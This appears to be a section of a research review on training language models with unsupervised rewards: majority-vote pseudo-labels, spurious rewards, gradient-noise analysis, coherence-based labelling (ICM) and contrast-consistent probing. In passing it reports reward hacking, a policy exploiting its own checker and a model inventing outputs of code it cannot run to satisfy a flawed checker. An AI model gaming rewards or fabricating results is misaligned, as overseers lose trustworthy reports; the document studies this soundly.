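Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such cases are hard to repair because they generally can't be identified without outside supervision. The paper's method therefore deals only with errors that come from drawing too few samples. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most existing repairs still rely on how often the model produces an answer.

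### Adding a second model or a check

Yang, Bian and colleagues tested Co-RL, in which two models learn from each other's votes, by training pairs of models from different families on mathematics problems. One model in each pair saw reworded questions. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Co-RL | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
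| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL beat TTRL by 0.8 to 3.4 points. It also scored slightly higher than training on gold labels, but most of the benchmarks differ from the training problems, so this result is better evidence about transfer than about label quality.

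The benefit was much larger late in training, after TTRL had collapsed, when accuracy on MATH-500 was about 22 points higher with Co-RL. The benchmark scores behind the table show a gap of only 2 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they presumably come from before the collapse.

Majority voting is harder to apply to programming, because two correct programs rarely have the same text and a script can't count them as matching answers. Yang, Bian and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics carried over to code. Averaged over three programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 52.4% to 53.5% with TTRL and to 56.3% with Co-RL. Llama 3.1 8B started at 46.8% and fell by about half a percentage point with either method. Training Llama on gold labels for the mathematics problems didn't improve its programming either, so the quality of the votes can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

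For code, running the program is a more natural source of reward than agreement. Absolute Zero, which He et al. cite, generates its own programming tasks and runs the solutions to determine their reward. LADDER does something similar for integrals, which can be difficult to find, but a computer can check a proposed answer numerically at a few points. Unlike a majority vote, such checks don't become less reliable as the policy changes.

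He and colleagues tried a weaker version in which the model does the checking. In the Countdown puzzle, it must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to verify. The reward was the model's own judgement of whether its expression reached the target. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate as the policy exploited the checker, but they recovered, and real success kept rising throughout. The success rate of an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% to over 80%. The base version learned with only one of two checking prompts, so this reward still depended on the prompt's wording.

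### Would any reward have worked?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a serious objection to much of this evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% almost regardless of which reward they used.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the gold label | 29.1 |
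| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training on majority votes gained only 5.7 points more than training on rewards assigned by coin toss. A large gain for this model on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that its votes were a good training signal.

One explanation is that training made a useful existing behaviour more common. The model often writes Python code in its solutions, although it can't run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. During training, the share with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy to 57.6%. That accounts for only 8 of the 21 points gained, so something else must have contributed.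 The later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on step size, which can strengthen behaviour learned in pretraining even when the reward carries no information.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this explanation and two others, and describes the question as open. One alternative is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. The other is that strong models of any family improve under many rewards.

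The reported starting accuracy may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers of this type, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than standard evaluations of the same models, often because of prompts, answer formats or length limits. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the standard score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 64.3%. Measured from that score, the coin toss gained 6.5 points and voting gained 12.2. Zuo and colleagues' gain for the same model would shrink from 37 points to about 19.

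Newer problems and other models are better tests. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, gold labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from rewards unrelated to correctness, and some got worse. Shao, Li and colleagues also reran TTRL on these model families and often found no gain, although Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B.

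In the Co-RL experiments, TTRL raised MATH-500 accuracy from 49.6% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 43.8% to 50.2% for Llama 3.2 3B. Training on gold labels raised it to 53.2% and 53.8%, respectively. Majority voting therefore produced roughly two fifths of the gain from gold labels for the 8B model and two thirds for the 3B model.

To show that majority votes caused an improvement, an experiment has to compare them with an uninformative signal on the same model, even if that model is outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

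CANON comes closest to meeting that standard. It improved Gemma 4 E4B and SmolLM3 3B on all five benchmarks tested, by 1.6 to 15.4 points, and improved LFM2.5 8B on four of the five. Its placeholder control, which produced almost no gain, was run only on Qwen3-4B.

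## Measurements of whether wrong labels cancel out in training

A majority vote on a single question only returns the answer the model already gives most often, so it adds no information about which answer is correct. Yet He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong, and the model got better at other questions. To explain this, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) propose in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the damage from wrong labels depends less on how many there are than on whether they push the model in the same direction, because each training step adds up the effects of many questions.

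### From one question to a batch

A gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. For one question, GRPO adds up the contributions of the sampled answers:

question gradient = Σ advantage × gradient of log-probability

The batch gradient is the sum of the gradients for the individual questions, and each training step moves the model's parameters in that direction. All the questions share these parameters, so training on one question also changes the model's answers to the others.

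Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. That figure understates the share because their measure of change grows with the square of the step size. When the step was ten times smaller, the measured change was a hundred times smaller. Taking square roots gives a share of about 3% to 9%, which is still small.

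A wrong label has little influence on its own question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions analysed. By a first-order estimate, the training step based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

### A shorter step or a wrong direction

The votes and the gold labels give different gradients only on questions where the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's batch gradient into two parts:

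vote gradient = (1 − β) × gold gradient + E

E is perpendicular to the gold gradient. The number β is the shrinkage, so with β = 0.2 the step goes only 80% as far in the gold direction. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of the gold gradient. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes the direction of the step. With no shrinkage, R = 0.25 turns the step by 14 degrees.

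Whether E is large depends on how the errors add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 that all point the same way add up to an arrow of length 100, but if their directions are random, the sum is typically about 10 long. In general, for B arrows of typical length s,

(length of sum)² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

where ρ is their alignment, roughly the average cosine of the angle between two of them. A small alignment matters in a large batch. With 256 arrows of length 1 and ρ = 0.02, the sum is 39.5 long, compared with 16 for ρ = 0.

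Applying this formula to the errors and to the gold gradients gives the study's Proposition 2:

R² = ε (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong label, s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the errors and the gold gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g are their alignments.

Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, the lengths are equal, the gold alignment is 0.02 and the batch has 256 questions. If the errors are independent, their alignment ρ_e is 0, so R² is 0.3/6.1 and R is 0.22. If ρ_e is 0.04, R² is 0.3 × 4.03/6.1 and R is 0.445. The next table repeats the calculation for other batch sizes.

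| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, independent errors | Misdirection, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.445 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.42 |

Larger batches remove the independent errors but not the shared ones, so the error cannot fall below 0.3 × √(0.04/0.02), or 0.42. At that level, the step is still 23 degrees from the correct direction.

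Wilson and colleagues say that independent errors cancel "however often the labels are wrong". This is true of misdirection, but the errors can still shorten or reverse the step. If every reward has a probability f of being flipped, independently of the others, the expected gradient is (1 − 2f) times the gold gradient. The expected step is therefore 40% as long when f is 30%, and it points backwards when f is 60%, even though the expected misdirection is zero.

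In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a more general factor, J, which is 1 minus the sum of the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects right ones. Their theory predicts that a model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

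The idea that random errors average out predates this work. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) describes an experiment in which image classifiers still reached over 90% accuracy after researchers added noisy labels amounting to 100 times the original data. The new question is whether the errors in a model's own votes are independent enough to average out.

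### Correcting the cosine for noise

If votes were as good as gold labels, the cosine between their gradients might be expected to be 1. But even two gold gradients from different sets of questions are far from parallel, because most of each question's gradient is specific to that question. Wilson and colleagues therefore divide the questions at random into halves A and B and calculate three cosines:

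X: votes on A against gold on B

Y: gold on A against gold on B

Z: votes on A against votes on B

corrected cosine = X / √(YZ)

The noise from sampling questions lowers all three cosines. The division removes this effect, so the result estimates the cosine between the vote and gold gradients for a batch of unlimited size. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the estimate is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.

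| Model, before training | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The corrected cosine is 1 within error on all five models, and values above 1 are sampling error. But the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. The interval for Llama 3.2 3B goes down to 0.92, which is about the cosine that the shared errors in the worked example would produce in an unlimited batch. The interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base goes down only to about 0.99, an angle of 9 degrees.

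Direct measurements of alignment also suggest that the errors are independent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an alignment of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the vote's errors, alignment was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

*What If Consensus Lies?* warns that GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a large advantage to a winning answer with few votes, which may well be wrong. If the winning answer gets 2 of 16 votes, each of those two responses has an advantage of 2.65. Wilson and colleagues calculated the corrected cosine with and without this division, and the results differed by at most 0.01, so the extra weight on such answers barely changed the expected direction of the whole batch.

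### Questions the model never gets right

The comparison excludes questions where all 16 sampled answers were right or all were wrong, because gold labels give no gradient on them. This removed 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. But when all the answers are wrong, the vote still rewards the most common one.

With every question included, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still within error of 1, but the misdirection in this batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote's step in the gold direction also grew, from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold step, as calculated from the reported lengths. Rewarding popular wrong answers to questions the model never solved seems to have moved it further in the gold direction.

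Answer format could explain some of the shared direction. At the start of training, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had no final answer that the script could read. These responses earn 0 with either gold labels or votes, so both train the model to finish with a readable answer, and this effect is similar for every question. Wilson and colleagues didn't compare the votes with a reward for readable answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the shared direction comes from format and how much from better reasoning.

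### The same number of errors in a different pattern

Wilson and colleagues then compared different rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Some were gold rewards with errors added, either at random or by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The rule acts like a judge that favours short answers whatever the question.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine |
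|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| 30% random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| 10% flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| 20% flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| 30% flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Match with one randomly chosen answer | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Model's own confidence, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |

Flipping 20% of the rewards at random did not change the expected direction of the training step, but flipping 20% according to response length reduced its cosine with the gold direction to 0.29. Flipping 31% by length turned the step slightly away from the gold direction. The learned reward model did nearly as well as majority voting, but its interval, 0.974 to 0.991, lies below 1. It appears to score certain kinds of response higher on every question, and a larger batch would not remove that bias.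 The confidence reward did worse on the two Llama models, with cosines of 0.76 and 0.79.

Random errors can still do harm when they leave the expected gradient direction intact, because they make each step much noisier. With 30% of labels flipped at random, gradients from two halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.27, compared with 0.84 for gold labels. The correction hides this extra noise.

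Training results collected in *Checking the Checkers* show that this noise can harm training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, not far below its 75.9% without flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with the rewards flipped on 30% of questions, and in another experiment, flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The alignment of the errors also isn't enough to rank rewards. The reward model's errors had an alignment of 0.054, higher than the 0.043 when 20% of labels were flipped by length, but its cosine was far better. The reward model's scores aren't limited to 0 and 1, so part of what counts as error may be a longer step in the gold direction. The corrected cosine is a more useful test, and a developer with gold labels for a few hundred questions could calculate it before training.

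### Errors that grow during training

A cosine measured before training can miss an error that the policy later learns to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose errors they had chosen. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

Accepting every response that contained a certain word did much more harm. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the accepted word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front of a normal solution. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the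 start.

Another of their tests fits the idea that errors in a shared direction don't cancel out. When a checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct number on either side, accuracy stopped improving early. A second checker accepted only those on one side. It made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Errors on both sides can partly offset each other, but one-sided errors keep pushing the model to answer too high or too low.

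### What sharpening explains and what it leaves out

He and colleagues treat each question separately in their account of sharpening. In their single-question experiments, the batch's whole gradient came from one question. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per batch, so the other questions had far more influence. The two accounts are compatible, and both are needed to explain the training results.

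Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold labels and once with votes, using the same questions in the same order. They then tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of them absent from the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 majority answers (20%) were right, compared with about 7% between two sets of samples from the trained model. Only 3 of the 68 correct majority answers became wrong. Shared parameters can explain the corrections on problems outside the training set, while sharpening each training question separately can't.

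Most of the improvement still looks like sharpening. The next table shows accuracy gains on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Measure | Trained on votes | Trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 answers | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Training on votes produced 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on gold labels did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. Majority-answer accuracy rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold labels. These results are close to what sharpening alone would produce, since it would improve single answers but not majority answers.

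Neither account explains why training on gold labels came to do better even though the expected steps pointed the same way. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, so noise in individual batches is probably not the main reason. Questions that provide a training signal only when votes supply the labels might contribute, since the main comparison of gradients excludes them.

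### Returning to the same questions

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found a less favourable balance when models voted repeatedly on the same benchmark questions. Across three models, performance got worse on 21.6% of questions, and only 0.7% changed from unsolved to solved. These figures aren't directly comparable with Wilson and colleagues', which count changes of majority. But a model that votes on the same question many times can keep repeating the same error, and those errors won't cancel.

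The damage varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 questions, although its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%. Wilson and colleagues trained only the base version of Qwen3-4B, so their results may not apply to models with weaker starting answers.

Wrong labels can also do harm if they stay fixed. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the supposedly wrong labels from *Spurious Rewards*, which came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. They removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. Some of the surprising gain from wrong labels in *Spurious Rewards* may therefore have come from correct ones.

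Zhu and Kang then trained the same model for three passes through the data. Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels than with clean labels, and 9.8 points lower with all labels wrong. Training on wrong labels alone was no better than rewarding the model for using the required answer format. This supports the suspicion that format accounts for part of the direction that right and wrong labels share.

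A test by Wilson and colleagues suggests that the age of the labels also matters. At step 20, they replaced the current model's votes with the original model's. The original model's majority answers were right on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for the current model's. But a training step on the original votes moved only 63% as far in the gold direction as a step on gold labels, compared with 98% for a step on current votes. Fixed votes made training more stable in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, so this loss may sometimes be worth accepting.

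If another model supplies the labels, some errors cancel within a single question. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) gives an argument from speech recognition. If the labelling model transcribes "sheep" as "ship", and the model in training writes "sheep" in all its samples, every sample loses the same amount of reward, so the advantages don't change. The wrong label matters only if some sample also contains "ship". Errors in a majority vote don't cancel this way, because the label is always one of the model's own answers.

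### From single steps to a full training run

Independent errors within each batch could still add up over time if each step's total error pointed the same way. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine of 0.030 between two steps' errors, compared with 0.400 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if each step's error had pointed in a random direction.

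By the earlier formula for adding arrows, the shared part of the errors would start to dominate their sum after roughly 33 steps at an alignment of 0.03 (1/0.03 ≈ 33). The training runs lasted 26 steps, and the measurements of error across steps ended at step 11.

The result at step 10 is also uncertain. The vote's misdirection was 0.62, up from 0.43 at the start and compared with 0.24 at step 20, and even gold gradients agreed poorly with one another. The noise was too high for a corrected cosine. A second run with a different random seed showed the same pattern, which Wilson and colleagues can't explain. They say the match between votes and gold labels holds at every checkpoint they examined, but they could confirm it with this measure only before training and at step 20.

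All the gradients come from mathematics problems with short final answers. They also exclude the effect of the optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step and could change the direction of the overall update. No reply to the October 2026 study, and no independent replication, appears to have been published by early December. A replication would need to run for hundreds of steps to reach the stage where training on majority votes has collapsed in other experiments.

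## Labels chosen to fit together as a set

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for choosing labels that fit together across many questions instead of voting on each one. ICM searches for a set in which each label is easy to predict from the rest and no two contradict each other. The developer then trains a model on these labels or puts them in its prompt as worked examples.

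### Scoring a set of labels

Every item is a claim, such as "this solution is correct", and every label is true or false. ICM hides one label, shows a pretrained model all the other claims with their labels, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for each label. The sum of the log-probabilities is called mutual predictability, and the full score is

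score = α × Σ log P(label | its claim, all other labelled claims) − contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The coherence that Qiu and colleagues defend in theory is similar, but predicts each label only from those before it.

People supply simple rules for what counts as a contradiction. Two different answers to a sum can't both be right, and response A can't be both better and worse than response B. Wen and colleagues define their indicator as a check that two labels are consistent, but then subtract it. Taken literally, this would penalise consistent labels, so the indicator must be 1 for a contradictory pair and 0 otherwise.

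The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its tests without doing what it is supposed to do. Exactly one of statements 1 and 2 can be true, and the same goes for 3 and 4. The next table gives the scores of three sets of labels, using invented probabilities, natural logarithms and α = 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value.

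| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | α × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The top row has the correct labels. The second row reverses every label and also has no contradictions, so only the model's existing concept of harmlessness distinguishes the two sets. The bottom row has two contradictory pairs, which the formula counts once in each order. It still gets the best score because a label that never changes is very easy to predict. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

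Mutual predictability also only weakly distinguishes a set of labels from the same set with every label flipped. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.76 to statements 2 and 4 both being true, 0.16 to both being false, and 0.04 to each mixed case. Both true is then almost five times as likely as both false. But mutual predictability scores each label by its probability given the other label, which is 0.95 when both are labelled true and 0.80 when both are labelled false. Multiplying the scores of the two statements gives 0.90 for the correct labels and 0.64 for the flipped ones, a ratio of only 1.4.

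### Building the set one label at a time

With thousands of items, there are far too many possible sets to score them all. ICM therefore builds one set gradually:

1. Pick a few items, typically eight, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another item. It may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
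4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two items and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by Δ, keep the new set with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the old one.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that accepts some changes that lower the score early on to avoid getting stuck. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly, making the search less likely to accept such changes. A new label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by about 5.3, unless it makes other labels easier to predict. Under the published schedule, the search would accept that loss 59% of the time at first and about 1% of the time after 2,560 steps.

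Wrong initial labels could lead the search to a mirrored set, in which every label is reversed. Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, by making all the initial labels wrong. Accuracy dropped only moderately, which suggests that the later steps can correct early mistakes.

### Close to gold labels on four tests

The main tests used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 70 billion for the rest. The table shows accuracy on separate test items.

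| Task | ICM labels | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Blogs: which post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% |

Without training or examples, the models scored 48% to 60% on the first three tasks. On Alpaca, each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority choice of four people. ICM therefore beat single annotators, and the table doesn't show how it would compare with a panel.

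The TruthfulQA result needs a larger caveat because its consistency rule uses the gold labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Two answers to a question must receive the same label if their gold labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule allows only "all true" or "all false" for these, so a model that recognises one wrong answer also labels the others correctly without having to judge them. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the consistency rule.

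The blog task shows that consistent labels can still be inaccurate. Five people were given pairs of posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to be by a man. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test items. The only contradiction that counted was saying that each post was more likely than the other to be by a man, and the annotators could hardly do that because they had to choose one post from each pair.

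Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves the sun and prefers any poem that mentions it, then used ICM to label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the unlabelled poems reveals this preference, and the model's judgement of a poem's quality does not depend on whether it mentions the sun.

### Coherent errors and random errors

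Wen and colleagues tested whether other labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well as ICM's. They took gold labels and flipped some at random until the set was as accurate as ICM's, then tried each set in the prompt. ICM's labels worked substantially better on every task tested.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated the comparison with survey questions. Feng is also one of ICM's authors. A model had to predict the most common answer in a given country or political group. With ICM's labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B was right on 71.7% of questions about countries and 81.9% of those about US political groups. With gold labels, it was right on 71.2% and 81.0%. When the labels were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, the model scored about eight points lower on both than it did with ICM's.

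This need not conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that random errors in rewards did less damage to the gradient than errors that depended on the length of the response. ICM's errors follow the model's existing judgements, so learning from them may change little, while a rule that favours short answers pushes the model towards new behaviour. The amount of data also matters, because random errors can average out over a large batch of gradients but have less chance to do so across the hundred or so examples in a prompt.

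The survey results also show where the method depends on the model's knowledge. ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil. OLMo-3-7B, a small model, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets.

### An assistant scored by another model

Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The responses were too long to fit into one prompt, so they divided the pairs into groups, trained the model on the labels of all groups but one, and had it relabel the group left out. They trained a reward model on these labels, which supplied rewards for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels.

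The two assistants had similar average scores. The one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, and its chat scores rose about 2.5 times as fast.

However, a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded the responses, rather than people or an answer key. Opus is closely related to the model that produced the ICM labels, and Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. The tie is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison by people would have been.

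Wen and colleagues also compared the reward models with the labels in RewardBench. The ICM version reached 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but the version trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two difficult subsets, the human-trained version scored 66%, while most of the others were close to chance. The ICM version beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels, so ICM may be most useful where human labels are scarce.

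### Simpler methods do almost as well

Shrivastava and colleagues examined which parts of ICM produce the gains. They began with prompts containing a few randomly labelled examples. On the main tasks, this alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labelled ones. Randomly labelled examples can't teach a model which claims are true, but they show it the task and the format of the answer.

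They then tried bootstrapping, in which a model labels some items, uses those labels as examples when labelling more, and repeats. Combined with a rule against contradictions, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and 91% to 99% when they fine-tuned the models. ICM's more elaborate search could therefore show only a small advantage on these benchmarks.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blogs, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to 60%. A developer without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. The search also took hours on four large processors for 256 items, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

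*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports more success, applying ICM to everyday moral judgements with four models. ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time, about as often as models trained on human labels did. On another benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, where the model judges which of two situations is more pleasant.

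Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut social bias by more than half, but this result is harder to interpret. The test counts how often a model fails to affirm that some group has, or should have, a human right. A method that answered "true" to everything would apparently get a perfect score, and ICM is known to sometimes fail by giving every item the same label.

Nearly all these tests used at most a few thousand training items. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number from about 2,000 to 30,000, the results of training on gold labels improved by around ten points. Most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers didn't test ICM at that size. They attribute the gap to a large set of gold labels teaching the model something new, while unsupervised methods only bring out what it has already learned.

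### An older dispute about consistency and truth

Researchers were arguing about whether consistency can identify truth before ICM existed. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to know what a model represents as true even when its written answers are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's internal activity for each and subtracts the average for all "yes" or all "no" statements, so that the final word itself gives less away. A simple probe then converts the activity into a probability that the statement is true. Training the probe requires no labels, only the loss

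[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small only when at least one of them is close to zero, so the probe can't minimise the loss by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. In one test, a prompt full of wrong answers reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still reached 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported results for the more accurate assignment.

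They argued that CCS works because few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the conditions. For example, a probe could give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and give the "no" statement the opposite. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* also points out that such consistency is to be expected of any binary variable.

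The proof shows that an irrelevant property can get a perfect score, but not that training would find such a property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, many of the CCS probes learned to distinguish the two words instead of distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the final word of the statement, but in either case the probes hadn't found the truth about the review.

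Consistency may not have been responsible for CCS's successes. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction in which the data vary most and does not use consistency. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired statements, it scored 70.1%, barely below CCS.

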